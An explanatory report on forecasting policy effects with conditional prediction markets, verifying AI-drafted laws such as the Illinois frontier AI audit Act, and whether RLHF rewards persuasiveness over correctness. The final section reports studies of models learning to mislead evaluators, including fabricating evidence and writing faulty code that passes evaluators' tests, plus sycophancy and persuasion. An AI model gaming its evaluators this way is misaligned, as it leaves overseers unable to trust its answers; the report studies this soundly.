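Suppose there is a 70% chance that the next few years will be quiet and a 30% chance that they will be dangerous, with reckless competition and many near misses. Suppose also that the government is much more likely to adopt the mandate in the dangerous world, and that audits halve the risk of an incident in either world.

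| | Quiet world (70%) | Dangerous world (30%) | Conditional forecast | Risk if a lottery chose the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mandate | 10% | 80% | | |
| Incident risk without mandate | 5% | 40% | 8% | 15.5% |
| Incident risk with mandate | 2.5% | 20% | 16% | 7.75% |

There is a 0.7 × 10% = 7% chance that the world is quiet and the government adopts the mandate, and a 0.3 × 80% = 24% chance that the world is dangerous and the government adopts it. So if there is a mandate, the chance that the world is dangerous is 24/31, and the risk of an incident is about 16%. Without a mandate, the chance that the world is dangerous is 6/69, and the risk is about 8%. A government that chose the option with the lower forecast risk would reject a policy that halves the risk. Both forecasts are correct, so scoring them would not reveal the problem, however often the same situation arose.

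Prediction market estimates of a decision's effect can be misleading when a confounder influences both the decision and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which the choice of US president does not change the risk of a nuclear attack, which is 2 in 7 either way. The market estimates are nevertheless 1 in 3 for one candidate and 1 in 4 for the other, because events in North Korea influence both the election and the attack.

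Dynomight found a real market from 2022 that might have had this problem. Traders gave an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Most of the gap probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian aircraft clashing. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to escalate in other ways.

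One remedy is to make separate forecasts for quiet and dangerous worlds and weight them by 70% and 30%. In the example, this gives the correct 7.75% and 15.5%. But everyone has to agree on what the confounders are and how to recognise them. Anders_H also points out that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Ten yes-or-no confounders would require 2,048 conditional forecasts for two options. A reader replied that far fewer may be enough when the causal links are sparse, but this only helps if someone knows what those links are.

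### Dynomight against Hanson

Neither side denies that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but they disagree about whether a sensible design can avoid the problem. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, writes that a decision maker wants to know what each option would cause, while the markets estimate what will happen given that it is chosen. He says he discussed the problem in a 1999 talk and two 2006 papers.

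Anders_H thought a government could solve the problem by committing in advance to choose whatever the market favoured, so that nothing else could influence the decision. Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025) that this doesn't work either. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a market, and the coin with the higher price gets flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back.

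Coin A is the better choice, but the contract for coin B is worth more because other traders may find out whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will bid up the price, the flip will go ahead and early buyers will win. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and early buyers will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a prediction site that mostly uses play money, with coin B's true nature to be announced a day before the close. Traders soon bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. But the prices were right when the market closed, because by then everyone knew coin B's nature. Dynomight therefore devised a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately, and an equal chance that coin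 B's nature becomes public.

The announcement is then equally likely to come before or after the market closes. The fair price is about 74 cents for coin B and 60 cents for coin A. Under the same rules, a trick coin with only a 43% chance of being the good kind would still cost slightly more than coin A. A market that closed before the announcement would therefore choose the trick coin, even though coin A is much more likely to land heads.

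In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. To avoid this, he recommends letting people with access to the decision maker's information trade, and having the decision maker announce the timing shortly before deciding. If the timing is uncertain, he recommends a market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

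A reader of Dynomight's post defended the markets differently, arguing that traders whose own bid would decide the outcome can't assume that others have checked the coin, so they should bid what they believe. On this view, prices for options that are unlikely to win may be wrong, but the market will still choose the best option. The argument doesn't help with the 43% coin. If a trader pushed that coin's price below coin A's and the market then closed, all bets on the 43% coin would be cancelled and the trader would gain nothing.

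For audits, the bias in the forecasts depends largely on what officials know that traders don't. If everybody can see that the world has become dangerous before the last trades, the forecasts will be 20% with the mandate and 40% without it, and the difference will reflect the mandate's true effect. If only the government has the evidence, its decision will reveal some of it, and the forecasts will be biased again. Hanson's remedy would then require officials to bet on secret information, and the price movements could reveal it to foreign governments. His conditions are realistic for many company decisions, but much harder to meet in national security.

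### Deciding by lottery

If a lottery chose the policy, the conditional forecasts would match the causal effects, because a mandate would be no more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Dynomight describes a way to use random choice only occasionally. The government rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, it cancels all bets and chooses the policy as it likes, and it may consult the prices. On 20, it chooses the policy by coin toss and the bets stand.

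In the audit example, the coin toss would lead the government to the wrong choice once in 40 times, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the average risk of an incident. The average increase is small, but when the coin rules out audits in a dangerous world, the government has to accept a 40% risk instead of 20%. If traders doubt that it would follow the coin toss, prices will drift back towards the biased ones. Bets also have to count only on a roll of 20. If they counted every time, and the government still chose by coin toss once in 20 times, the forecasts would be about 15% with the mandate and 8% without, almost as misleading as before.

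Hanson has also suggested using decisions that are nearly random, by making bets count only if an election is very close. A market on the mandate could similarly count only if the legislature passes or rejects it by a few votes. Dynomight objects that a narrow result may have effects of its own. For example, developers might find it easier to ignore a mandate that barely passed.

### Paying for honest forecasts

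Even without a confounder, experts may have a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70% and agrees about B. The expert can earn money only by improving the forecast for A, which is scored only if the manager hires A. So the expert pushes B's forecast below 70% and collects the reward when the manager hires A, the worse developer.

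Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no scoring rule prevents this if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that truthful incentives require a decision rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen. If the manager is certain not to hire B, outcomes under B cannot affect anyone's pay. Two experts who disagree only about B would expect the same pay for any given report, so no payment rule can make both strictly prefer to report honestly.

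If every option has some chance of being chosen, one way to stop experts from gaining by steering the decision is to divide the score by the probability of the option chosen. An option with a 5% chance then counts 20 times as much when it is chosen, and one with a 95% chance counts about 1.05 times as much, so each forecast earns on average what it would have earned if its option had been certain to be chosen. This also removes the confounding, provided that only the forecasts and the lottery influence the choice. Dynomight's theorem that no payout rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs is consistent with this result, because it assumes that all bets are cancelled whenever the price is too low.

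The weighting makes the worst case expensive. Suppose the sponsor of an ordinary market could lose at most $10,000. With the weighting, the sponsor could lose $200,000 if the less popular option has a 5% chance of being chosen, and $1 million if it has a 1% chance. The average cost stays the same, because the large payments are rare. But a government that wants to be almost sure of choosing the better option has to be ready for almost unlimited losses.

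Experts can also owe large sums for bad forecasts. To prevent this, *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes selling them contracts that pay one dollar divided by the option's probability, so a winning contract on the 5% option pays $20. Buyers can't lose more than they spent, but the sponsor bears the risk, and no fixed deposit is certain to cover it because traders can buy any number of contracts.

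Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would do this in practice, and call hiring a slower developer for the sake of a better market "simply not credible behavior". Their proof also assumes that experts care only about the market's reward. Developers facing audits would be among the best-informed traders, and they might be willing to lose money in the market to avoid the mandate.

### Forecasting a proxy

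Another approach is to score experts on something that doesn't depend on the decision. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, assume that the decision maker has private evidence about the options. The experts forecast this evidence, and the decision maker scores their forecasts against it right away. Since the experts' pay no longer depends on which option is chosen, the decision maker can simply choose the best one.

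For example, a ministry could commission a confidential study of whether audits work and ask experts to predict its conclusion. Suppose the study and each expert's own evidence are right two times out of three, and audits are as likely to work as not. An expert whose evidence suggests that audits work should then give a 56% chance that the study will conclude the same (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). Each forecast therefore reveals what the expert knows about whether audits work, and the ministry can combine the forecasts.

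This requires independent evidence and experts who don't collude with whoever holds it. If the ministry's study and the experts share a blind spot, the experts earn money for predicting the study's mistake. Peer prediction has the same weakness. If the ministry has no evidence of its own, it can pay one adviser a share of the benefits and use that adviser's evidence, or use peer prediction to get evidence from two people.

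Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method only in a simulation with three learning programs and two options. After about 5 million rounds, the simulated decision maker chose as well as an ideal reasoner that could see all the evidence. A ministry making a one-time decision about audits has no practice rounds to learn how much to trust each report.

### Which questions survive the conversion

Hanson's favourite test case is whether a large company should replace its chief executive. Open Philanthropy (2014) reports that he wanted to run such markets for the Fortune 500 and guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million. The decision is clear-cut, owners mostly accept the share price as a measure, and the consequences appear fairly soon. Hundreds of companies would also provide enough decisions of each kind to compare prices with results, although the confounding would remain.

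The memo on chip-making equipment lacks nearly all of this. Forecasters could still usefully estimate whether the rival will produce a certain machine by 2031 if the restriction is in place. But justifying the restriction requires a comparison with what would happen without it, and that comparison will never be scored. Dynomight advises treating conditional markets like observational studies, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

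The audit question is an intermediate case, because a regulator could turn part of it into an experiment. It could audit half of all new model releases, chosen by lottery, and record whether a serious flaw comes to light in each release within six months. Forecasts for audited and unaudited releases could then both be scored against many outcomes. If the true rates were 20% without an audit and 10% with one, the expected difference would equal the 95% margin of error after about 200 releases. The experiment would still miss some of the effect if the chance of an audit led developers to take more care with every release.

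AI forecasters make this kind of conversion much easier. Writing and answering 2,048 conditional questions would exhaust a group of human experts, but an AI system could do it in an afternoon. It could also forecast the results of a hundred possible experiments. Dynomight suggested a similar approach for human bettors in 2022, which was to run a random 5% of the proposed trials to settle the bets and use the forecasts to decide which others to fund. Comparing the forecasts with the results of the trials that go ahead would show how far to trust the forecasts for the rest.

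But making more forecasts doesn't produce more outcomes. If all 2,048 answers are about the same mandate, at most one of them will ever resolve. The incentive problem also remains, even though an AI system has no use for money. If developers trained a system on its unweighted scores for the options that people chose, it might learn to steer people towards options on which it scores well, as the expert did with the manager.

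Instead of using conditional forecasts, a government can ask an AI system directly how the risk would differ with and without the mandate if a lottery decided whether to impose it. This is the right question, and the answer might be good, but nobody can score the answer unless the lottery is held. Without the lottery, the system's record on ordinary forecasts is only indirect evidence of the answer's quality, because a system can predict well from correlations without identifying what causes what.

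## How can AI-drafted laws, rules and compliance analyses be checked?

Illinois has enacted an audit mandate like the one imagined in the last section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no earlier US law did so. Whether a person or an AI system drafts such a rule, a reviewer can ask four questions, each harder to answer than the one before: do its sources exist and support it, is it consistent with itself and with higher law, does it give the intended result in particular cases, and will it have the promised effects?

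Governments have begun to use AI to draft laws and regulations. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run an AI system that would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to the Dubai Media Office. *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, on Schneier on Security, notes that other countries were already using AI to write legislation. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80–90% of the writing, and that the department's top lawyer, who wanted rules that were "good enough", later said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

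These figures measure speed, not errors. In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, seemed to lack the text that would have become law. That omission is easy to notice, but staff would have to catch subtler mistakes, and the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

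### Do the sources exist and support the claim?

Looking up a court case takes a minute or two, yet invented cases keep reaching judges. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. Some of that growth may come from judges looking harder. The database omits invented citations that no court noticed, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

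A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading AI tools for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. These tools search a legal database before they answer, which makes an invented case less likely but doesn't stop a tool from misreporting a real one. Current tools may do much better. *Handling Hallucinations* also quotes a new court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a case is accurately cited takes far longer than checking that it exists, because someone has to read it.

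An error in a press summary of the Illinois Act shows why it matters to read the law itself. Hoodline (2026) reported that the annual audits would start on 1 January 2027 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The Act sets the start at 1 January 2028 or after those 90 days, whichever is later. Checking that the Act requires audits would not catch the error. Searching the Act for 1 January 2027 would not catch it either, because a different duty, to file a disclosure statement with the state, begins on that date.

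This check failed in Australia, where the consultancy Deloitte charged the government about $290,000 for a report on its system for penalising welfare recipients. Paoli (2025) reports that it cited academic papers that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. According to a letter from Deloitte, the report was dated 4 July 2025 and the first press article about suspected AI use appeared on 22 August. The errors therefore stood for seven weeks, until an academic who knew the field recognised them. The references in question included a book on welfare law, cited with page numbers, according to a media enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", and it repaid part of the fee.

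Fortune (2025) reports, in an article about a similar case in Canada, that Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system and said the changes did not affect the findings. That may be true, but then the findings did not depend on those sources, and the reader still needs to know what supports them. A conclusion can be right even if a citation for it is false. In a press report that Zeta carried, one commentator notes that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. The same report quotes Linda Kevins, a New York judge, on the time and money that the court and the other side waste when citations are invented.

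### Is the draft consistent?

Software can list every cross-reference in a draft and every term without a definition. The Illinois Act became law with errors of both kinds. One clause exempts from public-records requests any employee report "made under Section 30". Section 30 is a general statement that other laws still apply, and employees report wrongdoing under Section 20. Read literally, the exemption protects no reports. A court would probably read it as meaning Section 20, but an employee deciding whether to come forward would have to rely on that. Another clause sets a penalty for operating a "large frontier model" without a filing. The Act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model".

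Some mismatches are harder to classify. The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10, which covers safety plans and public reports, so the audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15. Yet the Act lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting. The Act therefore seems to require more of a federal audit than of an Illinois one. A program could flag this, but someone who knows what the legislators wanted would have to decide whether it is a mistake.

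Consistency with higher law depends even more on judgement. US courts expect a federal agency to reach a rule through reasoned decision-making, and they look for its reasons mainly in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule. One employee recalled that the presenter at the Department of Transportation called most preamble text "word salad" that Gemini could produce. A preamble that a model writes to fit a rule already chosen may read well and cite real studies, but it isn't a record of why the agency chose that rule, so the agency's own staff could be unable to defend the rule in court.

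### Five test cases for one threshold

A rule can pass both of these checks and still apply to the wrong people. Engineers test a program by running it on cases whose answers they know, and a rule can be tested the same way. The people responsible for the policy write down the result they want in each case, and someone else works out what result the text gives.

The Illinois audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the bill's sponsor describes its target as the largest AI developers, those building models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies below are invented, and all but the bank have trained a model above the computing threshold.

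| Test case | Does the text require an audit? | What the case exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A lab earns $80 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue owns 30% of it and appoints two of its five directors. | Only if that company "controls" the lab | No definition of control |
| A developer earns $600 million in 2027, $450 million in 2028 and $700 million in 2029. | In 2028 and 2030, but not in 2029 | The duty lapses even if the models stay the same |
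| A Korean developer earns 720 billion won, almost all of it outside the United States. | Yes at 1,400 won to the dollar ($514 million), no at 1,500 ($480 million) | No exchange rate and no geographic limit |
| Customers pay an unrelated cloud company $700 million to use a lab's model, and the lab receives $400 million of it. | Only if the lab's gross revenues include the cloud company's share | No definition of gross revenues |
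| A bank with $20 billion in revenue adapts an open model that another firm trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using a thousandth as much computing. | Yes on one reading, no on another | Doubt about who has "trained" an adapted model |

Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding audits by putting its lab in a small subsidiary, which is presumably the aim. But affiliates also include companies under common control, so if one investment fund controls a tiny lab and a supermarket chain, the chain's sales count towards the lab's $500 million. The legislators may or may not want that result. Defining control as holding more than half the votes would settle the first case in the table, but not this one.

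The second case is more a question of policy than a drafting error. Releasing a developer whose revenue has fallen makes sense if legislators care about its ability to pay for audits, but not if they care about danger, because its models are as risky as before. A smaller gap is that the 90 days' grace runs from when a developer "first qualifies", so this developer gets none when it qualifies again in 2030. This hardly matters, because the Act requires an auditor "annually" and sets no deadline within the year.

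Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the law reaches any developer, including a foreign one, whose models are accessible to users in the state. The audit duty is written even more broadly, because it lacks the disclosure duty's limit to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois. Read literally, it covers a Korean developer with no users there. A court would probably require some connection to the state, but a drafter could add that requirement in a short clause.

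The bank's case is the most likely to cause a dispute. The Act adds the computing for the original training to the computing for later adjustments, so the bank's version is above the threshold. The bank needs a yearly audit if adjusting a model counts as training it, but not if only the original training counts. Requiring the audit would be hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft of 19 May, had two sentences on this. One released the original developer from responsibility for other people's versions, and the other covered anyone who made a modified version and met the definition for that version. The enacted Act contains neither sentence, and comparing the two texts doesn't show whether the legislators rejected the idea or thought it obvious.

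A person can work through these five cases in an afternoon without a legal database. An AI system could write hundreds, including cases just above and below the threshold. The intended results must come from people with the authority to decide them. If one model drafts the rule, invents the cases and supplies the expected answers, a misunderstanding of the policy could affect all three, and every test would pass despite the error.

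### Translating statutes into code

Some rules are precise enough to run as programs. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presented a programming language for them, mainly for taxes, pensions and family benefits. Statutes are awkward to program because they tend to state a general rule and then change it in later paragraphs. Under Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, people who sell a home they have owned and lived in for two of the past five years pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly, if either spouse meets the ownership requirement and both have lived there long enough. Otherwise the limit is the sum of what each spouse would get if unmarried. Catala lets someone translating a statute into code write the general rule and its exceptions in the statute's order, and match each piece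 of code to its paragraph so that a lawyer can compare them.

Suppose a woman has owned and lived in a house for years, her husband moved in a year ago, and they sell it for a profit of $400,000. He hasn't lived there long enough, so only $250,000 of the profit is tax-free and they owe tax on the other $150,000. If the translator wrote "either" where the statute has "both", the program would report no taxable profit. It would still run without errors and give the right answer for every couple who had lived together in the house for two years.

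Merigoux and colleagues proved the core steps of their compiler correct in the proof language F*. The proof starts from the Catala code, so it doesn't cover mistakes in translating the statute into Catala. A lawyer who knows the particular benefit or tax has to check the translation with a programmer, which is why the researchers designed Catala's wording with lawyers.

A formal translation of the rules for French family benefits revealed a bug in the official implementation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes the bug to fine distinctions in the law that became visible only when the rules were written out formally. This kind of error can be found without the official programmers admitting a mistake or a family complaining. If two independent translations give a family different amounts, at least one is wrong, and a lawyer can check the statute to find out which.

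AI makes it easy to produce a second translation, but models may misread the same sentence in the same way. *Closing the Loop* cites a test in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a program can have valid syntax and still misstate the law, as the one with "either" instead of "both" does. The paper proposes that a language model translate statutes into an extension of Catala, and that a small trusted program, independent of the model, check the later steps. Like the compiler proof, that program couldn't detect a mistranslation. The paper also proposes using the program's results as a reward in training, which could teach a model to repeat the mistake.

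Software can also search code for unwanted results. A type of program called an SMT solver determines whether any input satisfies a set of conditions. *DueList* (2026) extends these solvers to lists, such as the children in a household, and its test problems include code adapted from Catala programs for French custody scores, housing benefits and inheritance. These problems were meant to test the solver, not the law, but a ministry could use the same technique to check whether a pay rise ever leaves a family worse off, instead of testing a few hundred example families.

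Little of the Illinois Act could be translated into Catala code. Adding up revenues takes one line, but the translator must first declare every input and even specify how to count a period such as "two years". The translator would also have to ask the legislators what they meant by "control" and "gross revenues", which would have been useful to ask before the vote. Code also can't calculate whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety duties.

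### Why a breach is easier to confirm than compliance

A company could also ask an AI system whether the company is following a rule. The answer "in breach" is easier to check than "compliant", just as it is easier to prove that software has a flaw than that it has none. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If an internal email shows that managers knew of an incident on Monday morning, and the company reported it on Friday afternoon, anyone with the email and the report can confirm the breach. To confirm compliance, a reviewer would have to establish that no email, chat or meeting anywhere in the company shows knowledge of an incident that the company did not report in time.

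Errors also add up in a finding of compliance. Suppose an AI system reports that each of 40 requirements is met, and each report has an independent 98% chance of being right. The conclusion that all 40 are met would then have only about a 45% chance of being right (0.98⁴⁰). A reported breach depends on a single requirement, so a lawyer can check it without repeating the other 39 analyses.

Some breaches are less clear. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Two lawyers with the same documents could disagree about whether a statement broke this rule. The asymmetry is greatest for deadlines, filings and numbers, and shrinks as rules rely more on words like "reasonable".

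The Act requires auditors to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", a lower standard than full compliance, and to describe any material deviations. An AI compliance analysis could follow the same pattern, giving the evidence for each requirement and listing what the system didn't examine. Its conclusion would then be "no breach found in these documents", which another reviewer could test by reading them. Few outsiders will be able to do that in Illinois, because developers may restrict the auditor's copying and note-taking, and they publish the audit report with redactions.

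A developer can be correctly found to comply with the reporting rule even if it missed an incident, because the 72 hours begin only when it learns of one. The Act's incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, so a developer that never notices the deception has still complied.

### Will the rule have the promised effects?

None of these checks shows whether yearly audits will prevent a disaster, and forecasts of that have the problems described in the last section. A little evidence will come later from Illinois's emergency management agency, which must report to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregated form, and recommend any changes to the Act. The first report is due by January 2029, with another every year after that. The audits will have been in force for a year at most by then, so the first report is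 unlikely to show whether they prevented any incidents.

Faster drafting could make a law's effects harder to measure. In January 2026 the UAE presented a white paper in Davos describing a future in which law is no longer held in static documents. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* says businesses should expect rules to change more often if the plan succeeds. Quick revision lets a government fix a bad threshold within weeks, but if an audit rule changes every six months, no version lasts long enough for anyone to find out whether it reduced incidents.

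## When advice is hard to check, does persuasiveness take the place of correctness?

If a ministry can't find out for years whether an audit rule works, it will judge an AI system's advice on the rule partly by how convincing it sounds. Many of the people who help train such systems do the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a sample of answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings and then scores the system's attempts. This favours correct answers only to the extent that the raters, who are often in a hurry, can recognise them. Choosing between systems has a similar effect without any training, for example when a ministry tries five and keeps the one whose memos its officials like best.

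### How approval can rise while correctness doesn't

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a system's answers are correct. Judges approve 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the wrong answers that look weak and 80% of the wrong answers that look convincing. The table shows what happens to 100 answers if training changes 40 of the weak-looking ones.

| | Correct | Weak and wrong | Convincing and wrong | Approved | Share of approved answers that are correct |
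|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 45 | 5 | 48.5 | 82% |
| Training makes weak answers convincing | 50 | 5 | 45 | 76.5 | 52% |
| Training makes weak answers correct | 90 | 5 | 5 | 76.5 | 94% |

Before training, the judges approve 40 correct answers and 8.5 wrong ones. If training makes the weak answers convincing but not correct, the judges still approve 40 correct answers but now approve 36.5 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they catch falls from 83% to 27%, although they are as careful as before. If training makes the weak answers correct instead, the approval rate rises by the same amount, so a developer who tracks only approval can't tell the two results apart.

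Because the judges reward right answers and well-argued wrong ones equally, training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn. When the system has the relevant facts, giving the right answer may well be easier than inventing a good case for a wrong one. But nobody has all the facts about the effects of an export restriction, so in that case skill at arguing may be most of what the system can learn.

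### Did training teach models to mislead their evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers judged these answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story. In the second, the model wrote short programs. Ten students judged these, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

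RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers after training. On the reading task, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one training reward and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. In the reading task, the trained models cherry-picked evidence from the story or made it up. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

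Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the site of ICLR, the conference that had accepted the paper. They report that the code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length during training, and that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

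Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. Still, the original paper is now weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers give the model the text it has to answer questions about.

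In one way, the faulty version is closer to real strategic advice. The system could not know the right answer, and its scorer could judge only how good the argument sounded, much like an official reading advice about a rival country's plans. But the effect was fragile even under these conditions. When the critics made the same cuts again and kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

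Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, is a simpler way to win approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of ratings that Anthropic had collected for training. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was so flattering it was unreliable.

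Sycophancy is a particular problem for strategic advice because the person asking usually has a preferred policy. It is fairly easy to test for, even when nobody knows the right answer. An official can put the same question to the system twice, once as a supporter of an export restriction and once as an opponent, and compare the answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives this idea a theoretical basis, with a model in which varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately reveals how far the advice responds to the facts. The test can't expose a system that gives the same bad advice both times.

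### Why AI systems persuade so well

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They measured how much people's agreement with a position shifted on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, more than any of seven other prompts, including ones based on storytelling and moral appeals. A plain instruction to be persuasive shifted them by 8.3 points.

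The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims, mostly with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% otherwise. In another test, a model trained on earlier conversations predicted which of at least 12 replies would change a person's mind most, and the system sent that reply. Among the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This method is close to the optimisation for approval in the invented example, but it reduced accuracy much less.

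False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, gives a plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy. He suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

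A second set of experiments, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them closed only part of the gap. The gap vanished only when the AI had to write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

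Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims a group made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for a ministry, which may act on a memo within weeks.

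An adviser can mislead with true statements alone, so fact-checking would not catch every misleading argument. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that an export restriction would work, and will impose it only if the chance is at least 50%. If its adviser ran a study that settled the question, the ministry would act 30% of the time. An adviser who wants the restriction could instead run a weaker study that is always favourable if the restriction would work and favourable three times in seven if it wouldn't. The result is then favourable 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and the restriction would work in half of those cases. That meets the ministry's threshold, so it acts twice as often as it would after the conclusive study, although the adviser reported the weaker study honestly and the ministry reasoned correctly.

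The economic theory of Bayesian persuasion describes how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what information to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to AI systems and finds that stronger models gain considerably more influence in persuasion games. It also reports that revealing some information often persuades better than revealing all or none of it.

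### When does the truth have an advantage?

There is a good case that persuasiveness and correctness often go together. A true position usually has more evidence in its favour, and its defender doesn't have to worry about contradictions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites a finding that people rated true messages as more believable than false ones, whether people or AI systems had written them. The paper also suggests that more persuasive systems could improve public debate by finding the best arguments for sound but unintuitive positions. Arguments from models have also made people less convinced of conspiracy theories, including people who took the model for a human expert.

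The same paper gives the main reason for doubt. If a model can persuade people either to believe or to reject the same claim, its success can't depend much on whether the claim is true. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite experiments in which AI systems talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

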